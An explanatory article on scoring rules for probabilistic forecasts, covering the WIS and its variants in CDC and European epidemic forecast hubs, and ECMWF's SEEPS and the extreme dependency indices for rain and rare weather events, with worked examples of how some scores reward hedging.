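Some lower limit on scores was hard to avoid. Suppose a team makes 30 forecasts in a season, of which 29 average −0.6 and one assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurred. Without a floor, the team's average is minus infinity, regardless of the other 29. With a floor of −10, the average is −0.91, and the "skill" that CDC reports falls from 0.55 for the 29 forecasts alone to 0.40 for all 30. A floor of −20 would lower it to 0.29, and the theory of proper scores gives no reason to prefer either floor. In an earlier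 season, CDC also gave −10 to forecasts that a team failed to submit, so a missing forecast received the same score as one that had ruled out the actual outcome.

The floor makes the score improper because it limits the cost of ruling something out. Take a forecaster who sees a 1% chance of a very severe season, spread evenly over the 100 highest bins, so that each has a chance of 0.01%. If the forecaster reports this honestly and one of those bins occurs, the score is log(0.0001), or −9.21. Reporting zero for all of them would score −10, which is only 0.79 worse. It would also free 1% of the probability for the other bins, which adds about 0.01 to the score in the other 99% of cases. The expected change is

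$$0.99 \times 0.01005 - 0.01 \times 0.79 = +0.002$$

so the forecaster does slightly better by denying that a very severe season is possible.

This fault is much smaller than the one it replaced. Bracher's overconfident forecaster gained 0.27 under the multibin score, and the incentive here disappears once each bin has a probability above about 0.012%. But it affects forecasts of rare, severe outcomes, which are the outcomes hospitals most need forecasts to include.

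### Quantiles instead of bins

CDC had defined bins in advance for FluSight, but the organisers of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub had no practical way to do the same. The numbers varied so much between states and from month to month that bins narrow enough for a small state would have been far too numerous for the whole country. The teams were also working under time pressure.

The hub asked for quantiles instead. A 0.9 quantile of 200 admissions means the team sees a 90% chance of 200 or fewer. Teams submitted 23 quantiles, from 0.01 to 0.99, which give a median and 11 central prediction intervals. The 80% interval, for example, runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile. The same 23 probability levels work for places of any size.

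Calculating a log score from quantiles requires guesswork. An analyst could interpolate between neighbouring quantiles, but would have to assume a shape for the distribution beyond the outermost ones. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, 2% of outcomes will fall there. Bracher and colleagues point out that with more than 50 states and territories, this means about one outcome every week. Since the log score penalises these misses most heavily, the analyst's assumptions could decide the rankings.

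### The interval score and the WIS

Bracher and Reich had argued on opposite sides of the multibin dispute. They now worked together, with Evan Ray and Tilmann Gneiting, on the case for a proper score that would suit the new format. The weighted interval score (WIS) is an average of scores for single intervals. If a forecaster gives an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the interval score is

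$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}$$

Lower is better. The forecaster always pays for the width of the interval, and pays a penalty if the outcome falls outside it.

Suppose a team's 80% interval runs from 100 to 200 admissions, so $\alpha$ is 0.2 and $2/\alpha$ is 10. If 150 people are admitted, the score is the interval's width, 100. If 230 are admitted, which is 30 above the interval, the score is 100 + 10 × 30, or 400.

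Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest 80% interval. Raising the upper end by one admission always adds 1 penalty point but removes 10 whenever the outcome is higher still, so it helps only if the chance of a higher outcome is above 10%. The best upper end is therefore the point where that chance is exactly 10%, which is also the upper end of an honest 80% interval. The same reasoning applies to the lower end.

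With $K$ intervals and a median $m$, the WIS is

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

Multiplying by $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the $2/\alpha_k$ in the penalty. Each interval therefore adds a fraction of its width, plus the plain distance by which the outcome missed it. Say the team also gave a median of 140 and a 50% interval from 120 to 165, and that 230 people were admitted:

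| Part of the forecast | Width | Underprediction | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median, 140 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| 50% interval, 120 to 165 | 11.25 | 65 | 76.25 |
| 80% interval, 100 to 200 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Sum | 21.25 | 140 | 161.25 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 8.5 | 56 | 64.5 |

The WIS is 64.5 admissions, compared with 90 for a team that forecast 140 with no uncertainty. Most of the score comes from the penalty for underprediction, so the team can see that its forecast was too low rather than too wide. If the outcome had fallen below the intervals, the penalty would have been for overprediction.

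Bracher and colleagues used this split to compare two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead forecasts from FluSight's 2016/17 season. The average WIS was 0.25 percentage points for KCDE and 0.35 for SARIMA. Their intervals were about equally wide, so most of the difference came from SARIMA's larger penalties for outcomes that fell outside them. Both models' intervals were somewhat too wide, since the 80% intervals of KCDE and SARIMA contained 100% and 88% of the outcomes, respectively.

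The WIS needs no floor, because even a very bad forecast gets a finite score. With enough evenly spaced intervals, it approximates the CRPS. A 2014 energy forecasting competition had already used a score equal to half the WIS.

Bracher and colleagues then scored 26 models from the 2016/17 season with several scores. The WIS agreed almost perfectly with the CRPS. It also agreed very well with the multibin score, which suggests that it kept much of the tolerance for near misses that supporters of the multibin score had wanted, without the reward for hedging. It agreed less well with the log score, partly because of two models called FluOutlook. Their central estimates were fairly accurate, but they gave too little probability to extreme outcomes, which the log score penalized much more heavily than the WIS. The same three models ranked best under every score.

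### When proper scores disagree

Both the log score and the WIS are proper, but they can rank the same two forecasts in opposite orders. Bracher and colleagues give an example with two forecasts of a count, such as the number of hospital beds needed:

| | Forecast F | Forecast G |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 60 | 80 |
| Standard deviation | 31.0 | 26.8 |
| 95% quantile | 118 | 128 |
| Log score if the outcome is 190 (higher is better) | −9.37 | −9.69 |
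| WIS if the outcome is 190 (lower is better) | 105.3 | 88.9 |

(The original article gave the WIS values as 103.9 and 87.8. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022) published the new figures in *Correction*, and the order is the same.)

F gets a better log score than G because it is more spread out and so gave the exact value 190 a slightly higher probability. Statisticians call the log score local because it uses only the probability of what happened. The WIS is sensitive to distance, and G scores better on it because most of G's quantiles are closer to 190.

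Bracher and colleagues argue that G was more useful. A hospital using the 95% quantile to plan for a bad case would have prepared 128 beds under G and 118 under F. Both fall short of the 190 needed, but G comes somewhat closer. Bracher and colleagues add that the log score may suit users for whom a single badly wrong forecast would be very harmful, and that nobody had studied in detail what public health officials prefer. FluSight's floor would have further complicated the choice, because if the outcome had been 210, both forecasts would have had log scores below −10 and the floor would have made them equal.

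Propriety narrows the choice of score but doesn't settle it, because the choice also depends on how the forecast will be used. Someone comparing how well models describe an epidemic's behavior has reason to use a local score, which depends only on the probability a model gave to the observed outcome. For ordering hospital beds, it also matters how far the forecast was from that outcome.

### Cooke's objections

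Cooke (2022), in *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, doubted that scores of this kind are fit for evaluating experts at all. For example, an expert who gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total score whether the coin lands heads 100 times or 50 times, because heads and tails earn the same score. Yet 100 heads would be overwhelming evidence that the expert was wrong about the coin.

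This is correct, and it shows that an average score alone can't test whether probabilities are reliable. It can still compare forecasters, since a rival who had said 90% heads would have scored far better after 100 heads. Forecast hubs partly address the objection by also publishing coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside each interval. Coverage would show, for example, that a model's 95% intervals contained only 70% of outcomes.

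Cooke also showed that the interval score, where lower is better, can favour overconfidence. Suppose an expert thinks a quantity is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An honest 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95 and an honest 2% interval has 0.51, so an expert who may choose the level will choose a very narrow interval. Even the single point 0.5, labelled as a 40% interval, has a better expected score (0.833) than the honest 90% interval.

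The hubs avoid this by fixing the interval levels. An honest 40% interval would run from 0.3 to 0.7 and score 0.70, better than the false one's 0.833. Cooke accepts that a required level blocks the worst case, since the point 0.5 labelled as a 90% interval would score 5. The example gives hub organisers a good reason not to let teams choose which intervals to submit.

### Large places and epidemic peaks

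The WIS has the same units as the data, so errors in large places and at epidemic peaks dominate the average. Bracher and colleagues defended this because they thought a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur should score worse than a forecast of 2 when 4 occur, even though the relative error is the same.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* for scoring relative errors as well as absolute ones. Epidemics tend to grow by multiplication, particularly early on. Suppose weekly cases rise from 100 to 400, which is two doublings. A model that predicts one doubling is wrong by 200 cases, and a model that predicts three is wrong by 400. Both misjudged growth by one doubling, but absolute error penalises the higher forecast twice as much. It also penalises a model only slightly for failing to predict a new wave while case numbers are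 low, when a warning could be most useful.

They propose taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before calculating the WIS. They first add 1 to every count, because zero has no logarithm. The two forecasts above then have almost the same error, about log 2, or 0.69. The new score measures relative error and reflects how well a model predicted the growth rate. It also gives large and small places similar weight if forecast errors grow roughly in proportion to the counts.

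They checked this last condition on data from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. For the hub ensemble's two-week-ahead case forecasts, the WIS was roughly proportional to the median forecast raised to the power 0.88. A forecast of 100,000 cases would therefore have a typical WIS about 3,000 times that of a forecast of 10. After the log transformation, their typical scores differed by a factor of only about two, with the smaller forecast scoring worse.

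The transformation also changed the rankings. Bosse and colleagues compared seven models that had forecast cases and deaths in 32 locations between March 2021 and December 2022. The models' order on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their order by average score changed noticeably. The hub's ensemble remained first. For cases, a model called ILM-EKF did better because it tended to overshoot, which the new score penalized less. The hub's baseline did worse because it often gave a substantial probability to zero cases.

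The baseline's result shows a weakness of the method. On the new scale, an interval from 0 to 9 cases is as wide as one from 99 to 999, since both span a factor of ten after adding 1. A model can therefore score much worse for giving wide intervals when case numbers are too small to matter. Adding 10 instead of 1 would reduce the first interval's width from 2.30 to 0.64 and leave the second's almost unchanged at 2.23. Because the choice of constant affects the ranking, Bosse and colleagues suggest that organisers plot how much weight each location gets before choosing one. They also recommend publishing scores on both the original and new scales.

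The order of the steps matters too. If organisers calculate the CRPS first and then take its logarithm, the score becomes improper, because the logarithm shrinks the penalty for large misses. In one of Bosse and colleagues' simulations, a forecaster whose honest forecast had a spread of 1 would have got the best expected score by reporting 0.9.

CDC adopted the log transformation for its evaluation of the 2023/24 FluSight season, which began about a month after Bosse and colleagues' article appeared. It still left out national forecasts because the numbers were so much larger than the states'. CDC also says it compared each model's geometric mean WIS with the baseline's. A geometric mean is the exponential of an average logarithm, so using one to average the scores of individual forecasts would bring back the fault in the simulation. Using one to average ratios between models' mean scores,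 as Bosse and colleagues did, would be much safer. CDC's description doesn't make clear which method it used.

### Scoring the decisions that forecasts support

Another criticism of the WIS is that nobody derived it from a public health decision. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, point out that it does correspond to a kind of purchasing decision. If a hospital buys supplies at a cost $C$ per unit and loses $L$ for each unit it lacks, it should buy up to the $1-C/L$ quantile of its forecast need. The WIS averages the results over many such buyers with different costs and losses. But Bracher and colleagues chose the weights to approximate the CRPS, not to match the costs any health department faces.

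Gerding and colleagues started from a specific decision, which was how to divide a fixed stock of supplies among several places. They assume that the planner wants to minimise expected unmet need. The planner should then give each place the same forecast chance of running short, since otherwise moving a unit to the place with the higher chance would help. The allocation score is the unmet need that results, minus whatever would have been unavoidable even with perfect knowledge:

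$$\text{allocation score} = \sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i) - \max\Bigl(0,\, \sum_i y_i - K\Bigr)$$

Here $x_i$ is the amount sent to place $i$, $y_i$ is the amount needed there, and $K$ is the total stock.

In one example, a planner has 10 units of a resource to divide between two places and, based on the forecast, sends 2 to the first and 8 to the second. The places actually need 1 and 10. The second place is 2 units short, but 1 of those was unavoidable because the total need was 11, so the allocation score is 1. Doubling both forecasts would lead to the same allocation and the same score. The allocation score therefore tests whether a model gets the relative needs of different places right, but it can fail to detect errors in the overall level.

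The score is proper by construction, because reporting an honest forecast leads to the allocation with the lowest expected loss under that forecast. This holds for any decision with a measurable loss.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to US COVID-19 hospital forecasts from the Omicron wave, imagining a stock of 15,000 units to divide among the states two weeks ahead. These are some of the averages over 13 weeks (lower is better on both scores):

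| Source of the allocation | Allocation score | WIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Shares in proportion to population | 464 | none |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| Hub baseline | 594 | 93 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 1,473 | 155 |

The two scores broadly agreed, but the model with the best WIS ranked only fourth among the forecasts on the allocation score. The hub ensemble was the only forecast to do better than dividing the stock by population. The WIS could not have shown this, because dividing by population produces no forecast to score.

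Model rankings under the two scores differed more in single weeks. For 3 January 2022, near the peak, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models and the third-worst allocation score. Its forecasts were closer to the outcomes in many states, but allocations based on them would have given too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select had the best allocation score that week even though its forecasts were generally too low.

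The stock was hypothetical, and the test simplified need by counting each admission as one unit. The scores were also improper, because Gerding and colleagues had to reconstruct full distributions from the submitted quantiles and the teams had not known they would be scored this way. A hub could avoid this problem by announcing the rule in advance and asking teams to submit allocations, but it would still have to choose whose decision to score. Officials who use forecasts to keep the public informed may have no measurable loss. Gerding and colleagues propose adding allocation scores to the usual ones.

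### A score for usefulness that is not proper

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, wanted a score that officials without training in statistics could read. Their weighted contextual interval score (WCIS) requires the user to choose a threshold $\delta$, the error at which a forecast stops being useful. A single-value forecast $x$ then scores

$$\min\left(\frac{|x-y|}{\delta},\, 1\right)$$

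so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. For each interval, the WCIS uses the weighted interval score divided by $\delta$, again with a maximum of 1, and it averages these results with the score for the median.

In one test, Marshall and colleagues scored the COVID-19 hub's four-week-ahead hospital forecasts from May 2021 to May 2022. They based $\delta$ on how much each state had managed to change its number of hospital beds in the past, reasoning that a state could recover from an error of that size. The forecasts were much less useful when admissions were rising or falling quickly, and this pattern was similar across states. Every state's score is on the same 0-to-1 scale, which makes the result easier to explain than a table of WIS values.

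Marshall and colleagues report a demonstration that the WCIS is improper and advise against using it in competitions or to build ensembles. Its maximum of 1 is enough to let a false forecast beat an honest one. Suppose $\delta$ is 10 admissions, and a forecaster sees a 40% chance of 100 admissions, a 30% chance of 160 and a 30% chance of 220. An honest forecast has a median of 160 and an 80% interval from 100 to 220. The median is too far off to be useful 70% of the time and the interval is always too wide, so the expected WCIS is (0.7 + 1)/2, or 0.85. A forecaster who claims to be certain of 100 has a 40% chance of scoring 0 and otherwise scores 1, which averages 0.60. The false forecast gets the better, lower score because the WCIS penalizes an error of 120 admissions no more than an error of 10. Under the WIS, with the same median and interval, the honest forecast has an expected score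 of 22 and the false one 54.

Marshall and colleagues accept this because they intend the score only for looking back at finished forecasts. That is reasonable, and similar to Bracher's suggestion of publishing an interpretable measure next to a proper one. But the results depend heavily on $\delta$, so someone who chooses it after seeing the forecasts could make them look useful or useless. Teams would also have a reason to hedge if they expected to be ranked by the WCIS.

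### What the hubs use now

The WIS is still the main score for the American and European hubs, with some differences in how they apply it:

| Hub | Recent practice |
| --- | --- |
| FluSight (US influenza) | WIS on log-transformed admissions, relative to a baseline |
| US COVID-19 Forecast Hub | WIS for individual models and the ensemble |
| RespiCast (European respiratory diseases) | WIS, absolute error of single-value forecasts, and coverage |

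*A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, published in June 2026, uses the log-transformed WIS for every season from 2021/22 to 2024/25. CDC's *FluSight forecast hub* kept quantile forecasts of hospital admissions as the primary target for the 2025/26 season. The COVID-19 hub was still producing forecasts in October 2026, according to CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2025), and CDC's *Behind the Model* describes using the WIS to evaluate them.

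The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) runs RespiCast, which grew out of the European COVID-19 hub in November 2023. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers two winters in 26 countries. The ensemble beat the baseline in most countries on both the WIS and absolute error, but coverage showed that its intervals tended to be too narrow, which a team reading only the WIS rankings could have overlooked.

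The 23 quantiles have also become a standard outside the hubs. *EpiFlow* (Adiga, Chou and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test whether wastewater data improve hospital forecasts in Virginia, and calls the WIS and coverage standard metrics in the field.

FluSight has also begun to collect forecasts that could address a limitation of the WIS. Quantiles describe each week separately, so they don't show whether a team expects one high week or four in a row, which matters to a hospital that has to staff its wards for the whole period. The AI weather models that treated each location separately had a similar problem. In 2025/26, CDC let teams submit 100 sample trajectories, each a possible path for admissions over several weeks. It also accepted forecasts that gave each week a probability of being the peak, as in the old challenge. Scoring these means either converting them to quantiles or using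 another score, such as the log score.

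## Choosing a new score for rain and rare weather events

Around 2009, ECMWF wanted a single score to track the quality of its rain forecasts, but none of the usual scores was suitable. Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues (2010), in *A new equitable score suitable for verifying precipitation in numerical weather prediction*, listed the properties the score needed and derived a formula from them. Meteorologists who verify forecasts of rare events instead proposed a score, found faults in it, and fixed them one at a time.

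### What ECMWF needed

Daily rainfall forecasts are hard to score. Most places have many dry days and an occasional downpour, and a single downpour (or a broken rain gauge) can dominate the average error. The same amount of rain can be heavy in one place and ordinary in another, and pooling results from such places can make forecasts look more skillful than they are.

| Requirement | Design choice |
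| --- | --- |
| Assess dry weather and the amount of rain together | Three categories: dry, light and heavy |
| Allow averages over different climates | Categories and penalties depend on each station's own records |
| Treat all constant and random forecasts alike | Each has an expected error of 1 |
| Keep noise from hiding progress | A perfect forecast has an error of 0 every day |
| Encourage forecasts of the full range of weather | A system that never forecasts heavy rain can't do better than 0.5 |
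| Remain usable as the model's grid gets finer | Rain gauges provide the observations |

Rodwell and colleagues called their score the stable equitable error in probability space (SEEPS). "Probability space" means the score measures rain by how unusual the amount is for that place and time of year, rather than in millimetres.

A day counts as dry if the station records no more than 0.2 mm. ECMWF uses about 30 years of records for that station and month to set the boundary between light and heavy rain, so that light rain occurs twice as often as heavy rain. In Europe the boundary usually falls between 3 and 10 mm. An equal split would have lowered the boundary for Grenoble in June from 6.0 mm to 2.4 mm. Rodwell and colleagues preferred the harder test set by the higher boundary, even though it made the scores slightly noisier. They stopped at three categories because a score with four or more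 could not be equitable with the kind of penalties they had in mind.

### One station by hand

SEEPS is the average of two errors, one for whether it rains at all and one for whether it rains heavily. Each has the form

$$\frac{\text{misses}}{\text{expected events}} + \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{expected non-events}}$$

This score is 1 minus the Peirce skill score, except that it uses the numbers of events and non-events expected from the station's long-term records instead of the observed numbers. ECMWF can therefore score a single day. The ordinary Peirce skill score needs at least one event and one non-event. If an event occurs on 5% of days, there is a 21% chance that 30 days will pass without one.

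Take a station where half of all days are dry, a third have light rain and a sixth have heavy rain. In a 30-day month with exactly this mix, the forecasts might turn out as follows:

| | Dry observed | Light observed | Heavy observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry forecast | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Light forecast | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Heavy forecast | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The forecasts missed 3 of the 15 wet days and gave false alarms on 4 of the 15 dry days, so the error for any rain is 3/15 + 4/15, or 0.47. They missed 3 of the 5 days of heavy rain and gave 1 false alarm on the other 25 days, so the error for heavy rain is 3/5 + 1/25, or 0.64. SEEPS is the average of these two errors, 0.55.

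The same formula gives a penalty for each kind of mistake on a single day at this station:

| | Dry observed | Light observed | Heavy observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry forecast | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Light forecast | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Heavy forecast | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Someone who forecasts dry weather every day gets a penalty of 1 on the third of days with light rain and 4 on the sixth with heavy rain, for an average of 1. Forecasting light rain every day, or heavy rain every day, also averages 1. A system that forecasts light rain whenever heavy rain is coming, but is otherwise always right, gets a penalty of 3 on a sixth of days, for an average of 0.5.

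The penalties depend on the local climate. The penalty for forecasting light rain on a dry day is 5.00 at a station where 10% of days are dry, but 0.59 at one where 85% are. The penalty for forecasting a dry day when heavy rain falls is 2.22 at the wet station and 13.33 at the dry one. Always forecasting the usual local weather therefore gives a model no advantage.

### How stable SEEPS is

This formula turned out to be almost the same as one Joseph Gerrity published in 1992. The two differ in how they treat correct forecasts. Gerrity's score uses a version of the Peirce skill score that, for an event that happens 5% of the time, gives 19 points for correctly forecasting the event and about 0.05 for correctly forecasting its absence. A perfect forecaster would average 1 in the long run but score only about 0.05 in a month without events. Under SEEPS, a perfect forecaster has an error of 0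 in any month.

For imperfect forecasts, SEEPS is less noisy than Gerrity's score only when skill (1 minus SEEPS) is above one half. In 2008, ECMWF's forecasts outside the tropics were that skilful for the first two days. At longer ranges, Gerrity's score would have been steadier. Rodwell and colleagues thought the extra noise in SEEPS would matter less as forecasts improved. It also doesn't matter when developers test two versions of a model on the same days, because it affects both equally and cancels out.

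### What SEEPS revealed

Maps of the daily penalties show where a forecast went wrong. ECMWF's four-day forecast for 16 December 2008 predicted drizzle over large parts of northern Europe that stayed dry, and missed heavy rain on the south coast of France. Both mistakes stand out on the map, and the average penalty for Europe was among the highest of the year.

Rodwell (2011), in *Developments in precipitation verification*, broke down the score for Europe in the winter of 2009/10 by type of mistake. Forecasts of dry weather on days of heavy rain were rare at short range and more common further ahead, as expected, because the weather gets harder to predict. But forecasts of light rain on dry days added about as much to the error on day one as on day ten. Because this error was already as large on the first day, it probably came from the model itself, and developers were testing changes to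 the model's treatment of clouds to reduce it.

ECMWF also uses SEEPS to compare a new version of its model with the current one. In a test of 320 forecasts from April to September 2009, the newer version scored better at every lead time, and the difference was statistically significant at six of them. In late 2010, a version that tracked rain and ice in clouds separately improved the score most at short range outside the tropics. Such tests are far more sensitive than the yearly averages, which usually can't show that one year's forecasts were better than the previous year's.

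Over longer periods the progress is clear. Between 1995 and 2008, forecasts outside the tropics gained about two days of lead time at the same level of error. Forecasts from a fixed version of the model barely improved, although the observational data available to start them grew a hundredfold. Rodwell and colleagues concluded that the lasting gains came from better modelling, finer grids and better use of the data.

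### Limits of SEEPS

Even a perfect model would not score 0, because a model forecasts average rain over a grid box and a gauge measures it at one point. Rodwell and colleagues estimated the lowest achievable score by treating averages from a dense network of gauges as a perfect forecast, and got 0.20 for a 25 km grid and 0.28 for an 80 km grid. They described the effect as relatively small, but ECMWF's score for the first day was only a little above 0.4. In *Intercomparison of global model precipitation forecast skill in 2010/11* (2012), Haiden, Rodwell and colleagues attributed just under half of the first-day error outside the tropics to this mismatch. Someone who reads 0.4 as the model's own error will therefore underrate the forecasts. And because the lowest achievable score is lower on a finer grid, part of the improvement after a move to a finer grid may come from a closer match with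 the gauges.

ECMWF leaves out stations in months when more than 85% of days are dry, since the penalties there are large enough to make the average very noisy. In July and August this removes much of southern Europe. The heavy-rain category is also broad, so at a station where it starts at 8 mm, a forecast of 10 mm gets full marks on a day when 100 mm falls.

Haiden and colleagues compared models from five weather centres and found the same overall ranking with the new score, SEEPS, as with the ETS and the Peirce skill score. The main advantages of SEEPS were that it allowed errors to be broken down and scores to be averaged fairly over different climates.

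SEEPS can also encourage forecasters to exaggerate. Rodwell and colleagues found that randomly switching forecasts from one category to the next improves the score only for very poor forecasts. But a forecaster with some skill can choose which forecasts to switch. At the station above, changing "light" to "heavy" lowers the error by 3 if heavy rain falls and raises it by 0.6 if it doesn't, so the switch improves the expected score whenever the chance of heavy rain is above one in six, its long-term frequency. Where heavy rain falls on 5% of days, a 6% chance is enough. Under the Peirce skill score, Finley had the same incentive to issue extra tornado warnings. Rodwell and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover statistical adjustments made after the model has run. A physics-based model has no way to exploit the score, but a system tuned to SEEPS might learn to.

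### Why ordinary scores fade for rare events

Scores for extreme weather have another problem. As events become rarer, the ETS and the Peirce skill score usually fall towards zero, however good the forecasting system. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008), in *The extreme dependency score*, examined this with 6,266 UK Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland. They gradually raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, and at each step adjusted the forecasts so that forecast events were as frequent as observed ones. For heavy rain, the hit rate fell roughly in line with $p^{0.21}$, where $p$ is the frequency of the event. If it followed that rule exactly, the scores would be:

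| Frequency of event | Hit rate | Peirce skill score | ETS | Extreme dependency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 0.01% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.65 |

When events occur 0.1% of the time, this system catches over 200 times as many of them as random forecasts would, yet its ETS is only 0.13. Someone looking at the ETS could conclude that nobody can forecast very rare events.

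The extreme dependency score (EDS) in the last column measures how quickly the hit rate $H$ falls as events become rarer:

$$\mathrm{EDS} = \frac{\log p - \log H}{\log p + \log H}$$

Random forecasts adjusted in the same way have a hit rate of $p$, so they score 0. At Eskdalemuir, the Met Office forecasts settled near 0.65. Forecasting that the next six hours would be like the last six scored about 0.35.

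### Repairing the extreme dependency score

The formula leaves out false alarms, so a forecaster who warns every time has a hit rate of 1 and a perfect EDS. Stephenson and colleagues recognised the omission and advised publishing the ratio of forecast to observed events next to the score. Few scores are easier to hedge, yet they described the EDS as less prone to hedging than many others.

The EDS also depends on how often the event happens. Ferro and Stephenson's *Extremal Dependence Indices* gives an example of a system that has a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5% in two periods, so it is equally good at telling events from non-events in both. But its EDS is 0.59 when the event occurs 10% of the time and 0.34 when it occurs 30% of the time.

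In 2009, Robin Hogan and two colleagues proposed the symmetric extreme dependency score (SEDS), which replaces one $p$ with $q$, the frequency of *forecast* events:

$$\mathrm{SEDS} = \frac{\log q - \log H}{\log p + \log H}$$

Unnecessary warnings raise $q$ and lower the score, and warning every time now scores 0. But $p$ is still in the denominator, so in Ferro and Stephenson's example the score falls from 0.59 to 0.56.

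Ferro and Stephenson, who had both worked on the original EDS, removed $p$ altogether in 2011. When events are rare and forecast as often as they occur, the false alarm rate $F$ is close to $p$. Substituting it gives the extremal dependence index (EDI):

$$\mathrm{EDI} = \frac{\log F - \log H}{\log F + \log H}$$

Their symmetric version (SEDI) gives the same result if "event" and "non-event" swap places:

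$$\mathrm{SEDI} = \frac{\log F - \log H - \log(1-F) + \log(1-H)}{\log F + \log H + \log(1-F) + \log(1-H)}$$

Both stay constant in the example, at 0.67 and 0.71.

The table below uses Finley's forecasts to show the effect of each fix. The second row adds the 540 tornado forecasts from the earlier example, which correctly predict 11 more tornadoes. The third row shows a forecaster who warns every time except once, when there is no tornado.

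| Forecasts | EDS | SEDS | EDI | SEDI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finley's | 0.740 | 0.593 | 0.717 | 0.753 |
| Finley's, with 540 more warnings | 0.874 | 0.283 | 0.700 | 0.704 |
| A warning every time except once | 1 | 0.000 | 1 | undefined |

The extra warnings raise the EDS, cut the SEDS by more than half and slightly lower the EDI and SEDI. The last row shows a remaining fault in the EDI, which gives a perfect score whenever a forecaster misses no events and correctly says "no" at least once. The SEDI avoids this, but it is undefined if any cell of the table is zero, which is common with small samples of rare events.

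Ferro and Stephenson recommend adjusting forecasts before calculating any of these scores, so that events are forecast as often as they occur. No row above meets this condition. Even Finley forecast 100 tornadoes when only 51 occurred. Adjusting the forecasts would hide such over-warning, so they suggest reporting the original bias separately. An adjusted score measures how well a forecasting system could perform, but the public receives the unadjusted warnings. Some forecasts, including Finley's, can't be adjusted this way because they are yes/no statements with no threshold to change.

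The newer indices also share some of the older scores' weaknesses. They are equitable only in large samples, and Hogan and colleagues found that this condition can be hard to meet for the SEDS. The indices also mainly measure how fast the hit rate falls as events become rarer, so two systems can have nearly the same score for very rare events even if one catches noticeably more of them.

### Why a score can't have every virtue

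Some conflicts between requirements are mathematical, so better design can't remove them. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved this for propriety and equitability. Let $S_1(r)$ be the penalty for reporting probability $r$ when the event happens, and $S_0(r)$ the penalty when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is $b$ expects

$$(1-b)\,S_0(r) + b\,S_1(r)$$

For a smooth, strictly proper score, this must be lowest at $r = b$ for every belief $b$. Its slope there is zero, which gives

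$$\frac{S_0'(r)}{S_1'(r)} = -\frac{r}{1-r}$$

An equitable score must give every constant forecast the same long-run average. If the event happens with frequency $\theta$, then $(1-\theta)S_0(r) + \theta S_1(r)$ can't change with $r$, so

$$\frac{S_0'(r)}{S_1'(r)} = -\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

The first ratio changes with the forecast and the second is fixed, so no score can satisfy both conditions. For the Brier score, $S_0 = r^2$ and $S_1 = (1-r)^2$, which satisfies the first condition but not the second. Jolliffe and Stephenson suspect that the conflict extends beyond the averaged scores their proof covers.

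*Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, an earlier talk by Jolliffe and Stephenson, examines the expected Brier score of ensembles with no skill. Suppose an event happens on 20% of days. If each member of a ten-member ensemble predicts the event at random with 20% probability, the ensemble's expected Brier score is 0.176, while that of a constant 20% forecast is 0.160. The random ensemble's skill relative to the constant forecast is therefore −0.10, although neither contains any information about the day's weather. A small ensemble with a little real skill could thus appear to have none.

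Changing the baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the random ensemble becomes the baseline, its skill is 0, but the constant forecast then appears to have a skill of +0.09. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a system to beat the best unskilled forecast anyone can construct. Forecasters who only want to compare systems can avoid the word "skill" and report the scores themselves.

One way around the conflict is to give up strict propriety. Suppose a weather service turns each probability into "rain" if it is above the long-term frequency and "no rain" otherwise, then applies the two-category error from SEEPS. All constant forecasts then have an average error of 1, and nobody can gain by misreporting a probability. But where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 90% gets the same score by reporting 21%.

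Whoever chooses a score has to decide which property the forecasts need most. ECMWF chose equitability for its single rain forecasts. Rodwell explains that a proper score would have worked badly there, because scores of the Brier type would reward a model for always forecasting the category that contains the median, such as "dry" at a station where 60% of days are dry.

### Scores in use in 2025 and 2026

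ECMWF uses the CRPS as one of its main headline scores, for ensembles, and SEEPS as a supplementary headline score, for single forecasts. A committee subgroup recommended SEEPS, and Haiden and colleagues included it in the 2025 evaluation.

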